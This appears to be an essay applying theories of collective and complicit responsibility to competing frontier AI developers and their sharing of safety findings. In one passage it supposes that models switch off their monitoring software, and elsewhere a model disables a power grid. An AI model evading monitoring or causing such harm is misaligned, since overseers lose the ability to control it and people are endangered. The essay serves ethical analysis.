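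Petersson agrees with Copp that responsibility requires agency, but he thinks a group can have enough agency without a decision procedure. People say that an acid acts on a metal without supposing that the acid intends anything. They can think of several individuals in the same way, as one cause with its own powers, which Petersson calls a unit of causal agency. In his view, a group has jointly omitted to do something only if the members' behaviour results from attitudes they hold about the group as such a unit. The members must have been considering what *we* could do, and gone wrong in what they did about it.

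He tests this condition on an injured person trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. If causing the death by not helping were enough for blame, every pair of people who did not lift the girder would be equally to blame, including pairs who had never heard of the accident. So Petersson supposes that only two people know about it and considers different reasons why they might not act:

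- They have no way to communicate. Nobody is to blame.
- One of them refuses to consider what the two could do together. That person is individually responsible for the consequences of refusing.
- Both consider it and agree that a sudden joint pull would free the victim, but they argue over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies. The two may then be responsible as a group.

The developers can communicate, so they cannot use the first excuse. Their leaders support a slower pace but have not yet agreed on how to achieve one, so their situation has become more like the quarrel over "three" and "ten".

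On safety findings, the developers may be closer to the person who refuses to consider a joint effort. A company that decides what to publish by estimating how much of its lead it would lose is not considering what the developers could do together. If they all decide this way, they have not jointly omitted anything by Petersson's test, but Petersson would still hold each company individually responsible for refusing to consider cooperation.

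His condition also helps to identify who belongs to the group. He imagines a country whose people fail to overthrow a brutal regime, and argues that it would be absurd to blame illiterate shepherds who know nothing about how they might organise. He would blame particular people who could have got others thinking about what "we" can do but did not try. Similarly, a small company that nobody has approached about common safety measures would bear little blame, and much less than companies whose proposals the others would take seriously.

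### Knowing together what to do

Schmid wants to say both that the passengers failed as a group and that the passenger who tried to organise them is blameless. He thinks a group can be responsible without being organised if its members share practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

Schmid explains the kind of knowledge he means with a story from the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a shabbily dressed man in a mirror and did not realise that he was looking at himself. Suppose that Mach sees the man in the mirror rudely blocking an elderly person's way. He knows that someone is behaving badly but not that it is himself, so he lacks the knowledge that would make him responsible. In a group, the members have to be aware together that the failure is *ours*. One condition for this is joint attention, which means noticing the emergency together and not just separately.

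If the passengers have joint attention and nobody tries to organise a rescue, they are collectively responsible for failing to help, and each is personally responsible for not trying. If one passenger tries and another refuses, the failure is still the group's, but responsibility for it passes to the one who refused. Schmid calls that person doubly guilty, for not helping to mobilise the group and for preventing it from doing what was right.

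This account applies to the company that discovers the hidden fault in its model. Its rivals do not know about the fault, so there is no joint attention and no failure by the group yet. Schmid says that a person who sees an emergency and thinks someone else has missed it is responsible for establishing joint attention and readiness to act. For the company, that would at least mean telling its rivals that the fault exists. This might reveal less about how the company trains its models than handing over the test and the repair would.

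The developers already attend jointly to the danger of the race, as their employees' open letter suggests. But unlike Schmid's passengers, the developers have no shared knowledge of what they should do.

Schmid discusses another case from Sara Rachel Chant that is closer to a race. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child within sight is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up the last sip of water in his flask, but if anyone lowers his gun, any of them could be shot. Chant concludes that the three are collectively responsible for the child's death, although none is individually responsible. Schmid objects that she does not explain what makes the failure the group's own. He thinks the intuitive answer is that the three choose to threaten one another rather than help the child.

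Leo Gao's remark that nobody is willing to stop alone describes a standoff of this sort, but it gives each developer a weaker excuse than Chant gives each gunman. A company that shares a finding may lose customers or part of its lead, a much smaller sacrifice than being shot. OpenAI's pause in training also suggests that a company can sometimes stop for a while and survive.

### Deciding how to decide

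The company that found the hidden fault in its model can disclose it alone. If it keeps quiet, the failure is its own, and explaining what it did wrong doesn't require a theory of groups. The case might seem to fall under Held's first conclusion because, once everyone knows about the fault, it is obvious that each company should run the test and change its training, but no company needs the others' help to do this.

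The companies would have to act together to set up a lasting exchange, in which each discloses its findings and can count on the others to do the same. A reasonable person could be unsure what form this should take. The companies would have to settle who may join and what to do about findings that also make models more capable. Some critics would prefer a slowdown or outside inspection. It is also unclear whether the outcome would be favourable, since a careless developer might use what it learns to move faster.

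Held's second conclusion is therefore the relevant one. It would make the developers responsible for not adopting some way of deciding which findings to share and with whom, even if nobody can yet show which way of deciding they should have adopted. It applies only if some joint action is obviously necessary. People who think the danger is imaginary will deny this, but company leaders who have said publicly that the industry must slow down cannot easily do so. Tracy Isaacs takes up a further difficulty, which is how a group that does not yet exist can have a duty to form itself.

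Doan thinks accounts like Held's excuse too many people. He imagines the four friends from the television comedy *Seinfeld* joking outside a diner while their ordinary way of life contributes to climate change. A neighbour complains to a police officer that they are doing nothing. The officer asks what exactly they are failing to do, and tells the neighbour to come back when he has a clear solution. Doan replies that the purpose of holding people accountable is partly to get them to organise, and that this is most useful before anyone has a solution. He adds that those who want to excuse people until the solution is clear have never properly defended that limit.

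This criticism damages Held's first conclusion more than her second, that people can be responsible for not forming a group that could work out an answer. Doan quotes the political passage where she says this, but reads it as an attempt to extend conclusions from simple rescue cases to much harder problems. In the developers' case, the officer's question has a fairly precise answer. They are failing to set up a body, or even a regular meeting with agreed rules, that could decide what they should share.

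A developer might say that this is a job for governments. Schmid grants that in a well-organised society people normally leave such tasks to bodies like the police and the fire service, and that strangers have to act together only until the relevant organisation arrives. But the passenger in his example has already called the police, and she knows that she has to do more while the beating continues. Similarly, a company that has asked for regulation still has to do more while the race continues.

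### A danger the bystanders did not make

Doan lists several features that the rescue cases in this literature share. The bystanders are innocent and had no part in the problem before they failed to intervene. A single joint action would solve it, the risk to them is small, and success is certain. May's drowning child, Isaacs's rafting accident and Held's subway attack all have these features. The developers differ in every respect, most importantly because their competition probably creates some of the danger.

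Held's argument does not depend on the developers having created the danger. Suppose that several university laboratories that have never trained a frontier model could together run a safety test too expensive for any one of them. If it were obvious that they should do something, Held's second conclusion would apply to them just as it applies to the developers. The argument can therefore support a duty to organise, but only as a duty of general beneficence. It does not support the premise that those who jointly create a hazard owe more than bystanders do.

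If innocent strangers have to organise against a danger, then people who helped create it have an even stronger duty to do so, provided the sacrifice is about the same. Held's subway passengers would give up very little, whereas a developer might lose much of its lead. To apply the argument to developers, one would have to show that contributing to a danger increases the sacrifice that morality can demand. The subway case is no evidence for this, because none of the passengers helped the attacker.

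## Isaacs on obligations of groups that have yet to form

If the developers ought to set up a body that could decide which safety findings to share, somebody must have the duty to set it up. The body itself cannot, because it does not exist yet. In *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), Tracy Isaacs argues that a potential group already has a kind of obligation, and that thinking about this obligation helps each potential member see what to do. Her argument starts from an account of which groups can act.

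### Two kinds of collective agent

Isaacs holds that moral responsibility exists on two levels. Individuals are responsible for what they do and groups for what they do as groups, and neither judgement follows from the other. She thinks two kinds of group can act.

Organisations, such as companies and universities, have the defined roles and decision procedures that French looks for. An organisation can intend something that the person making the decision would not personally choose. Isaacs imagines a theatre festival whose artistic director has a low opinion of Broadway musicals but schedules two every season because popular shows are part of the festival's mission.

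A goal-oriented collective is a looser group whose members come together to pursue a joint goal. Examples include two people going for a walk together, a crowd doing the wave at a stadium, and the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. Such a group needs no rules or offices. Its members must share the goal, intend to do their own part, and understand themselves as members of a group pursuing it.

Like French, Isaacs thinks a group's blame does not automatically pass down to its members. In a review of *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts*, King explains that each perpetrator in Rwanda is responsible for his own contribution and not for the genocide itself. Similarly, an engineer who argued against a reckless release does not become blameworthy for it just because her company is.

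What a group does can change the moral character of a member's act. In one of Isaacs's examples, which King retells, a man raises $200 for cancer research in a charity run. He also helps raise a sum that no runner could have raised alone, and we would undervalue his effort if we ignored this. Similarly, a killing is graver when it contributes to a genocide. King finds the arguments compelling but remains unconvinced that the group's act is more basic than the member's.

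If the developers are racing as a group, a company that cuts a week from a safety test would be contributing to a collective wrong, which would make its shortcut worse.

### Whether rivals share a goal

Each developer is an organisation, but the developers together have no common structure, so they could be a collective agent only if they were a goal-oriented collective. The obvious goal, being first, does not make them one, because each company wants it for itself, only one can achieve it, and none is doing its part to help another win.

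Someone might reply that competitors can share a more general goal. In street hockey, one of Isaacs's examples of something nobody can do alone, each team wants to win, but both share the goal of playing a game. Perhaps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google likewise share the goal of building advanced AI, and compete only over who builds it first.

Unlike AI developers, the hockey teams need each other, because the game ends if one team goes home. If all of Google's competitors closed, Google could still build advanced AI, and would be under less pressure. Isaacs requires a joint goal, one that people can achieve only by acting together, or can at least pursue that way. The developers are more like several people digging for the same buried treasure, whose goals can be described in the same words but are separate because each wants to find it himself.

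An executive might sincerely say that their goal is for humanity to get advanced AI, whoever builds it. A company that acted on this goal would welcome a competitor's success and have little reason to keep its training methods secret. The developers do learn from one another's publications and hire one another's staff, but people can benefit from a rival's work without cooperating with that rival.

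The race therefore looks more like Isaacs's description of global warming, which she attributes to "noncoordinated parallel actions" rather than to any collective agent. The comparison is imperfect, because each developer speeds up in response to the others, whereas a driver seldom burns more petrol because other drivers do. Still, the developers are only reacting to one another, which is different from acting together.

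On this theory, then, the developers' racing is not a collective act, so they cannot be to blame for it as a group, and no company's shortcut is worse for being part of such an act. A critic who thinks each developer takes part in a wrong they do together needs an account of taking part that does not require a joint goal.

The developers could still become a goal-oriented collective for some other purpose. If each company slowed down as its part of a common effort, they would have a joint goal even while they competed for customers. Their leaders' public agreement with Amodei's essay is not enough to make them one, since a chief executive can want the industry to slow down without intending to act with his rivals.

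### Putative groups and putative obligations

Isaacs thinks that a harm no group caused may still need a group to remedy it. In her example, four people are relaxing on a riverbank when a raft carrying six children is swept towards a waterfall. None of the four could make a difference alone, but together they could divert the raft into calmer water at little risk to themselves. In King's version, a family's boat has capsized, and it would take at least four people to save them.

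Following Larry May, Isaacs calls the people on the bank a putative group, meaning one that does not yet exist but would have to form to solve the problem. She says the group has a putative obligation, which is roughly the obligation the rescue party would have if the bystanders formed it. She is reluctant to say that a merely potential agent has an actual obligation.

This applies only if a reasonable person could see what the group would be and what it would do. Isaacs takes this condition from Held and uses it to exclude absurd cases. The Queen of England, a colleague of Isaacs's and her third-grade teacher could probably do something useful together, but since it is not clear what, they have no obligation to form a group and do it.

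David Copp objects that creating a decision procedure or a shared goal is itself a collective action, so a group would have to be an agent already in order to become one. Isaacs answers that people do this all the time. When a wave starts at a stadium, a few people stand up and others join in, although nobody has agreed on a procedure and the crowd had no shared goal beforehand. An exchange of safety findings could begin in much the same way. Two companies could trade reports about one kind of failure, and others could join once they saw that it worked.

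The main use of a putative obligation is to show people what their own part is. A bystander who asks what he can do for the children will find no answer. If he asks what the four of them should do, he can see that they should divert the raft, and then that his part might be to hold one end of a rope. In an organisation, as Isaacs points out, the duty to pay employees becomes the payroll staff's duty to issue the payments. Those at the top have less definite duties but more of them, because they have more power over what the organisation does. Nobody can expect one person to solve a problem like global warming. If she does nothing, her failure is that she didn't do her part in an effort that could have solved it.

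Suppose one developer has seen its models switch off their monitoring software but cannot find the cause. A second has a technique for tracing a behaviour to its origin in training, but has never seen this failure. A third has neither seen the failure nor developed such a technique, but trains its models in the same way. Each might conclude that it can do little to help. If they think of themselves as a group for finding faults that their models share, the first should supply its records, the second should trace the cause, and the third should check whether a repair works on a different model.

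A body with this narrow task would probably meet the condition of clarity, since its members would be the companies that use the training method and its work would be definite. A body that pooled all safety knowledge might not, because people can still reasonably disagree about its membership and rules. Isaacs holds that without clarity there is no putative obligation. Her theory therefore seems to require less of the developers than Held's does, unless meeting to agree on a method counts as the clear action.

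People belong to a putative group because they could help, whether or not they contributed to the problem. Isaacs doubts it is useful to blame affluent Westerners as a group for world poverty, but she counts them as a group that could reduce it. A university laboratory that knew how to trace the fault would therefore belong to the putative group on the same terms as the developers. Her theory helps to divide a joint task, but it doesn't explain why those who created the danger should do more of the work.

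### An obligation with nobody to hold it

King objects that a group that does not exist cannot have an obligation. In the case of the capsized boat, each onlooker may have a duty to help form a rescue party, but this is an individual duty, and one can accept it without believing in collective responsibility. The rescue party itself has no duty because it does not yet exist. No one can say in advance who will be in it either, since a goal-oriented collective consists of whoever ends up sharing the goal and acting on it.

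Isaacs can answer part of this. She claims only that the obligation is putative before the group forms, and she notes that the group's identity is sometimes clear beforehand, as it is with the four people on the riverbank. The leading developers are almost as easy to list. But if only three of five companies joined an exchange, it would be unclear whether the putative obligation had belonged to the three or the five. It is also puzzling how a merely putative obligation could give any company an actual duty.

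Blomberg and Petersson (2020) raise a related difficulty about unorganised groups in general. Most attempts to explain why such a group seems to have an obligation assign the obligation to the group but address the demand to someone else who can deliberate, such as the individual members. Blomberg and Petersson find this separation problematic. Anyone demanding that AI developers pool their findings, for example, would have to address each company separately.

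Bill Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, goes further than Isaacs and argues that unorganised groups have actual obligations. In his example, two people share an office whose roof is starting to collapse, and email is the only way to reach the person who needs to know. Only one of them understands roofs, and only the other can use email. Wringe argues that the pair has an obligation to report the damage, which explains why one should dictate the message and the other should type it. If their skills were swapped, their individual duties would be swapped too, but the pair's obligation would stay the same. He concludes that the pair's obligation is more basic than the individual duties.

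Wringe could reply to King's objection by saying that an obligation requires only that its bearer be capable of acting. The two people in the office are not yet a collective agent, but they could become one. He also finds a loophole in Isaacs's view. If an unformed group has only a potential obligation, a member could reduce its own moral burden by preventing the group from forming. A developer that wrecked negotiations to exchange findings would escape everything the exchange would have required of it. Isaacs could still condemn the developer, since she counts a failure to join with others as a failure by the individual. But then, as King suspected, the individual's duty explains what went wrong.

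The argument from reversing the skills is also weaker than it looks, because a single rule for individuals, such as "help others prevent serious harm in whatever way you can", would produce the same reversal. Wringe considers a basic duty to cooperate along these lines and replies that it misdescribes the experience, since people in such an office would first think "we have a problem", not "I have a problem and must recruit someone to help me". This is plausible for people who share an office, but competing companies may never have thought of safety as a problem they face together.

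Holly Lawford-Smith takes the opposite position. Stephanie Collins writes in *Abilities and Obligations* that Lawford-Smith holds that unorganised groups have neither abilities nor obligations, and suggests that nobody can be obliged to bring about something they don't control. On this view, no company is obliged to ensure that the developers pool their findings, because none controls whether they all do. But each controls whether it discloses its own findings and proposes an exchange.

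Collins considers this standard of control too strong, and argues that unorganised groups can have abilities even if they lack obligations. In her analysis, such a group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do part of a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. Two journalists who each know a different scandal can together bring down a government, even if they work independently. Fifty philosophers at a conference lack the ability to all hit the bull's eye at darts tonight, although they might do so by a fluke. By this standard, the developers are able to pool their findings, because each can disclose what it knows, and if all of them do, the result will not depend on luck.

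An obligation, however, is supposed to guide decisions, and Collins argues that unorganised groups do not make any. If every member reaches the same decision, each has still decided separately. Promising to act if others act does not create a group decision either. A driver may decide to turn left if the car in front does, but the two drivers have not made a decision together. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on independent evaluators seems to be of this kind, since OpenAI's decision depended on Anthropic's but the two companies did not decide anything together.

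Collins limits her conclusion to very large groups such as humanity. She imagines God or aliens using a giant loudspeaker to order everyone to halt climate change. The order wouldn't help any individual decide what to do, because halting climate change is far beyond one person's power. But if the loudspeaker told five chief executives to share what they knew about a particular fault, each would have a fairly good idea of what to do next. Collins leaves open whether small groups can have a joint obligation, meaning one duty that several parties hold together, and allows that two people might more plausibly have one. Five companies are much closer to two people than to humanity, so her argument does little to rule out a joint obligation for the developers.

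### Being ready to act

For most purposes, it makes little difference to a company whether its duty to help set up an exchange comes from a group's obligation or is simply its own. The distinction matters more if every company is so unwilling that any attempt to organise the others would fail. In *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), Sean Aas discusses Collins's case of people on a beach who can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain, and supposes that they are all too lazy to help. If each had only a duty to try to organise the others, each could say that trying was pointless, even though something has clearly gone wrong.

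Aas says the group had an obligation to save the swimmer and failed to act on it. In his view, a group has an obligation to do something if it meets two conditions. First, each member must have an obligation to be ready to do its part once it is sufficiently sure that enough others will do theirs. Second, the group must be sufficiently likely to act if its members are ready. The group doesn't need a committee or voting rules beforehand, because its members' readiness is enough organisation. Unlike Isaacs, Aas believes such groups are real agents with real obligations.

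He supports this with a point about language. If the people on the beach look frantically for a way to reach the swimmer and do not find one in time, we say that they tried to save her. No individual tried to do that, since each person knew they could only help, so the group must have tried. Collins replies that if the group's trying is nothing more than the members' trying, we have no reason to include the group in our account. Even if Collins is right, the members may still have an obligation to be ready, which is the part of the theory that a company can follow.

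Aas begins his paper with the great powers of 1939, which resemble the developers more closely than people on a beach do. When Germany invaded Czechoslovakia that year, several major powers denounced the invasion, but the League of Nations could not coordinate a response. Aas thinks that the great powers should have intervened earlier and were partly responsible for the horrors that followed. Like the developers, they were rivals that could each make their own decisions, with no effective authority above them. The developers are better placed to cooperate in one respect, because each controls part of the danger, whereas the powers had to stop somebody else.

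Later in the paper, Aas is less sure that the powers had an obligation to act together. Their internal politics may have left many of them unable to do their part. If so, he says, they had no such obligation, and their inaction could have been very bad without being wrong. He thinks such inability is one of only three legitimate grounds for resisting a claim that a group has an obligation. The others are that the members lack sufficient reason to be ready, as when sharks surround the swimmer, and that their readiness would not lead to action, as when the people on the beach have no common language.

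The developers could not easily claim that they are unable to prepare. A chief executive might say that investors would never allow the company to share its findings, but a company can usually ask its board. The third excuse is also weak, since the companies can easily communicate. Mistrust and antitrust law could still prevent them from reaching an agreement, though.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether they have sufficient reason. A company that disclosed a finding alone might lose half its lead. But under Aas's condition, its duty is to be ready to disclose if enough others do, so it should consider what it would lose in an exchange, where it would also receive findings. For most companies that loss would be smaller. A company with far better safety research than its competitors would still give more than it received, so it would have the strongest case for staying out.

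### When others are likely to hold back

Even a company that favours an exchange may expect its competitors to refuse. Aas illustrates the problem with a towing firm. The owner has to provide a truck and somewhere to put the cars, the dispatcher has to take the call, and the driver has to hitch up the car. The driver doesn't have to hitch it up if the owner has provided nowhere to take it. But if each has to act only when the others do, and none of them cares enough to find out whether the others would, nobody has done anything wrong. Robert Goodin objects that such a rule lets badly motivated people excuse one another.

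Lawford-Smith proposes a stricter rule, that each member must either do its part or reasonably believe that not enough others will do theirs. Aas tests this on the bodyguards of the emperor Caligula, who can remove him only by killing him together. Surveillance prevents them from planning the attempt, and a guard who started one without support would suffer horribly. Each knows that the others are probably decent men, so he cannot reasonably believe that they would refuse to help. The rule would therefore require each guard to attack, which seems too much to ask when he also cannot be confident of their support.

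Aas then supposes that many of the guards are less decent than they seem and would falter if an attempt began. All the guards stay at their posts and do nothing, but those who are ready to join in have done all they owe and are blameless. Those who are not ready have failed, even though they are just as uncertain about their colleagues.

Two developers that publish nothing could differ in the same way. One is ready for an exchange, because it has drafted terms and authorised its safety team to start disclosing as soon as two competitors sign. The other isn't ready. It tells reporters that its competitors would never agree, but it has never asked them and has no plan for what to do if they said yes.

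Readiness can also require a member to remove whatever prevents others from learning that it is ready. Lawford-Smith argues that the German army was unable to assassinate Hitler, and so had no obligation to, because mistrust prevented too many officers from signalling that they would join a plot. Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the mistrust. If a code of honour stopped them from deceiving the secret police, and they could have abandoned it without too much danger, they should have done so. For an AI developer, the obstacle might be a confidentiality policy, or that no employee has permission to discuss failures with competitors. A company can change both on its own.

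A promise to share if others share may be worth very little. Aas warns against treating such conditional intentions as too easy to have, since a member must have a strong enough reason to act when the condition is met. Suppose a chief executive offers to disclose everything once every AI company in the world does so. He risks almost nothing, because he knows they will not. An offer to disclose if two named competitors do is better evidence of readiness, since he might have to honour it.

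Wringe's account of what members owe gives some companies a reason to go first. In his view, a member has a duty to do its part if the others are likely to do theirs, or if its doing so would make them likely to. The duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators suggests that a leading company can sometimes get others to follow. Wringe adds that the duty lapses if doing one's part would make the group less likely to succeed. A developer could argue that this exception covers giving away all its findings, because its competitors would then have no reason to join an exchange.

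That argument does not excuse a company that keeps quiet about the hidden fault in its rivals' models, since a warning helps the rivals even if they never offer anything in return.

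## Kutz on complicity and taking part in the race

On Isaacs's theory, each developer has a part in a group that could form to reduce the danger, but there is no group behind the racing itself, because the developers have no joint goal. A critic who still thinks that every developer shares in a wrong needs another account of what taking part in a wrong means. Kutz (2000) offers one in *Complicity*, a book about how individuals are connected to harms that come from the groups and institutions they belong to.

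Kutz challenges two principles that most people accept without much thought. As Levine roughly states them in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, I am responsible for a harm only if my actions made a difference to whether it happened, and only if I could control whether it happened. An AI developer could appeal to both by saying that the danger would be nearly as great without it and that it cannot control what its competitors release. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, adds that complicity also puts in doubt a third principle, that I am responsible for harm done by others only if I induced or forced them to do it. The separate-responsibility view depends on something close to this third principle.

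### The bombing of Dresden

In February 1945, some 8,000 Allied airmen in about 1,000 planes bombed the German city of Dresden and set off a firestorm that killed about 25,000 civilians by Hormio's figure and 35,000 by Levine's. Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each airman could say that he had made no difference and had no control over the outcome. By the two principles, none of them would be accountable for the deaths.

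Kutz thinks better evidence would not help, even if it let someone trace the particular fires that each plane's bombs must have started. What matters morally about the firestorm is that tens of thousands of people suffered and died, and that would still have been true if any one plane had been missing.

Levine compares an airman with someone who was at home in Iowa at the time. Neither changed the number of deaths, but the airman has a lasting moral connection to them. He ought to feel regret and examine himself, and perhaps support peace with Germany after the war. If he said he did not care because he had no effect on the number of deaths, we would think something was wrong with him. A developer may differ from the university laboratory in the same way, and Kutz tries to explain the difference.

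He finds it in the airman's participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does. One's part is whatever one ought to do for the group to achieve its shared goal. If you buy wine and I buy cheese for our picnic, we both have such an intention. We need no agreement, as long as our goals overlap enough and we are sufficiently aware that they do. Although I alone bought the cheese, we held the picnic together.

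Kutz also distinguishes the basis of accountability from its object. If I tell my little brother to hit you, I am accountable for his blow, which is the object. The basis is that I told him to. Kutz thinks the basis must always be a fact about the individual, because it would be unfair to hold people accountable only for being near someone else's wrong. The object can be something many people did.

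Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Hormio quotes, has one clause on the basis of accountability and one on its object. I am accountable for what other people do "when I intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". The object of my accountability is "the harm or wrong we do together", regardless of the difference I made myself.

Kutz supports the principle by pointing to how the people involved saw the bombing. Some airmen were indifferent to the suffering, some thought it a necessary evil and others regretted their part. But when they felt accountable, they felt accountable for what they had done together, not for any difference they had made individually. The exact contribution of each plane also hardly matters to someone who lived through the fire. These attitudes do not prove the principle, since people can be mistaken about what they are accountable for, but they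 suggest that the two ordinary principles leave something out.

### What accountability involves

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the same book, Kutz says that a participatory intention satisfies only the "threshold condition" of accountability. Whoever intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, but the form depends on who is responding and their relationship to the participant. If a friend betrays my confidence, I can forgive her, but my parents cannot forgive her on my behalf.

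According to Hormio, Kutz thinks people can be accountable for how they treat others, for what they cause, and for what their choices and associations reveal about their character. They can sometimes be accountable without being at fault. In one example, he lets the cat out and a wasp flies in and stings you. You have no reason to resent him, but he should still apologize and try to comfort you, because you were hurt through something he did. He thinks the same is true of the unintended consequences of what people do together.

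Suppose a developer shortens its tests to keep up with a competitor, then releases a model that disables a country's power grid, and people die. The victims' families could demand an explanation and compensation from the company. An engineer who built one component might feel guilty and want to apologise, but the families would not be entitled to treat her as they treat the chief executive. Other developers would have to decide whether to keep working with the company as before. None of these responses is the single correct verdict on what happened.

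People can also be accountable before any harm occurs. Kutz writes that people who reflect on their part in a collective wrong may recognise "obligations of disobedience, repair, or prevention". Prevention is the most important of these in a race whose worst consequences can still be avoided.

Margaret Gilbert complains that Kutz leaves it unclear what an individual airman is to blame for. The claim that he is to blame for destroying Dresden seems false, because no single airman destroyed the city, and Gilbert thinks the claim that he is to blame for taking part in its destruction is too obvious to need a theory. Hormio accepts the second, weaker claim but denies that it is obvious, since people often use the smallness of their contribution as an excuse. On this reading, if one developer's model caused a catastrophe, every developer would be accountable for taking part in the racing that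 led to it, but the others would not be accountable for causing it.

### Staff inside one developer

Employees of a developer take part in a joint project. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large manufacturer. The engineer suspects but does not know that the company also uses the modules to make land mines, which it sells to poor countries at war. He does not intend to help sell mines, but he chose to work for the company and could find out what it does, so Kutz holds that he is accountable to the mines' victims in some way. The clerk who ships the company's blenders and mines is also accountable, though less than the engineer, whose work requires more skill and thought. The vice president who sells the mines is accountable in a further way, because she intends to sell them.

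The staff of an AI company differ in similar ways. A chief executive who brings a release forward to beat a competitor intends to rush. A researcher who trains the model may only intend to build a good product, but she knows about the competition and her work helps the company compete. A safety researcher who argued against the early release still took part in making the model. She can be accountable in Kutz's sense without being to blame for the release, so his view is compatible with Isaacs's claim that a group's blame does not automatically pass to its members. She may have a duty to keep objecting, or to tell the public what she knows.

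Isaacs objects that everyone with a participatory intention meets Kutz's condition equally, which seems to make those who followed orders in a genocide as accountable as its leaders. Kutz can reply that the condition determines only whether someone is accountable, and that the degree of accountability depends on the person's role and how fully it commits them to the group's goal. This does not give exact shares of responsibility, but it explains why most people would expect more from a company's chief executive than from its caterers.

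It also means that employees cannot answer a complaint about the race by saying that their company's leaders decided to compete. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have recognised this. Signing did not end their part in their companies' work, but they used their position to ask for a way out of the race.

### Whether developers share a project

A participatory intention that the competing companies share is much harder to find. Each company can have intentions, since each is a group agent, and Kutz does not require them to have made an agreement. He even counts a game of chess as collective action, although each player tries to beat the other. But a chess player does his part in the game by making his moves, whereas a developer, as the comparison with street hockey showed, does not need its competitors at all. A chief executive asked about his company's part in the AI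 race could say what it had to do to keep up or to win, but not what it had to do for the developers to succeed together.

So probably no developer intends, at least in Kutz's sense, to do its part in the race. The Complicity Principle therefore does not apply to the racing, for nearly the same reason that Isaacs's theory does not.

This does not make the developers innocent. Suppose five private armies had bombed Dresden, each hoping to win a reward for destroying the same factory. Each army aimed carelessly because it feared another would get there first, and between them they burned the city. The pilots within each army took part in a joint attack, but the five armies did not act jointly with one another. Each army would still have to answer for more than the bombs it dropped, because it also hurried the others. Kutz's theory would be too narrow if the Complicity Principle were all it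 offered for such cases.

### Harm without a common project

Kutz recognises the problem. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of *Complicity*, he discusses what he calls unstructured collective harms, which result from "a confluence of individual behavior" that nobody coordinated. His main example is environmental damage. One driver's exhaust makes no significant difference, just as one plane made no significant difference at Dresden. But unlike the bomber crews, drivers are not intentionally taking part in a collective act.

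For these cases Kutz proposes a "quasi-participatory" basis of accountability, so called because the people involved are not contributing to a specific project. He looks for interdependent activity and shared values instead of a shared goal. As Hormio explains, drivers depend on one another to maintain the roads and cheap fuel that make their way of life possible, and they reinforce one another's habit of ignoring distant harms. The people who suffer from the pollution can see the drivers as a group even if the drivers never think of themselves as one.

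Kutz adds a reason based on character. If I refuse to join in a harm that will happen anyway, I show that I care about the people it hurts. If I join in because my contribution is too small to matter, others may suspect that I would be just as indifferent when it did matter. Hormio reports that Kutz does not present such symbolic reasons as moral demands. Kutz finds it plausible that some people will require themselves to refuse, especially when the sacrifice is small compared with the harm.

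Holly Lawford-Smith doubts that Kutz's theory can cover ordinary consumers. She argues that to be complicit in the exploitation of workers abroad, they would have to buy things with the intention of taking part in a collective failure to resist it, which she finds implausible. Hormio replies that this overlooks the quasi-participatory basis. In her view, consumers only have to intend to take part in a way of life whose harmful effects they can foresee. She admits that this idea may look like an ad hoc addition to Kutz's theory, but she thinks it isn't.

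The suspicion is reasonable for consumers, since a "way of life" can include almost anyone. It is less troubling in Kutz's example of gun sellers. They compete for customers and do not plan the crimes people commit with their guns, but they share trade networks and manufacturing standards, lobby together, and agree that selling such weapons is acceptable. Kutz concludes that the set of sellers who are routinely indifferent to the resulting violence is to blame.

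AI developers have similar ties. They read one another's publications, hire one another's staff, and use many of the same training methods. It is less clear that they share the gun sellers' indifference, since several of their leaders have publicly called for a slower pace. They may instead share the assumption that it is acceptable to keep racing until everyone else agrees to slow down.

Francis defends a version of quasi-participatory accountability for climate change, in which people are accountable for the outcomes of a group's behaviour when they identify with that behaviour and see themselves as taking part in collective action. Altman seemed to think of the AI companies this way when he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". But it would be odd if a developer could escape accountability by denying any connection to the others. Kutz avoids this problem by appealing to the victims'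 point of view, since the people in danger can see how the companies are connected whether or not the companies admit it.

### Between the bombers and the drivers

The race falls between Kutz's two main cases:

| Case | Common plan | Number of parties | Effect of one party | Response to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airmen over Dresden | Yes | About 8,000 | Negligible | They follow the same orders |
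| Polluting drivers | No | Many millions | Negligible | Very little |
| Frontier developers | No | A handful | Large | Constant and deliberate |

Whether the Complicity Principle applies depends on whether there is a common plan, and without one the developers are closer to the drivers. But most of the difficulties in holding drivers accountable don't arise in the race. A driver can reasonably feel anonymous among so many others, while there are so few frontier developers that the others notice when one changes course, and the public can ask each by name what it is doing about the danger.

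The size of each developer's effect matters even more. Kutz wrote about people who could truthfully say that they made no difference. In the three-firm example, one firm's departure cut the total risk by nearly half, so a firm in that position could not use this defense, even under the ordinary principle that he challenges. It could still say that it did not control the outcome, but it does control its own speed and therefore some of the pressure on its competitors.

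That pressure is not an accident either. Levine discusses drivers on the Washington Beltway, a busy ring road where everyone speeds. An average driver adds no danger to the road and would make it slightly more dangerous by slowing down alone. Few of these drivers think about any particular car as they keep pace with the traffic, whereas a developer chooses release dates with particular competitors in mind and knows that they do the same. Even if it does not want them to hurry, it can expect that they will.

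Kutz's gun sellers are therefore a better comparison for AI developers than the airmen or the drivers. The sellers are rivals without a common plan who carry on a dangerous trade under shared standards, and they can foresee the harm. If the comparison holds, each developer is accountable for taking part in creating the whole danger, not only for the risk from its own models. This avoids having to divide the total risk between developers, which none of the obvious methods did well. But the difficulty returns in deciding how much each company must do, because Kutz's theory has no way to measure that.

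Kutz's theory also gives only limited support for disclosure that requires a large sacrifice. The company that found the hidden fault could be accountable on a quasi-participatory basis and accept that it should help to prevent the harm. But if its reason to help is partly symbolic, and symbolic reasons are strongest when the sacrifice is small, the theory does not show that the company must give up half its lead by disclosing the fault.

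### Joining the race to make it safer

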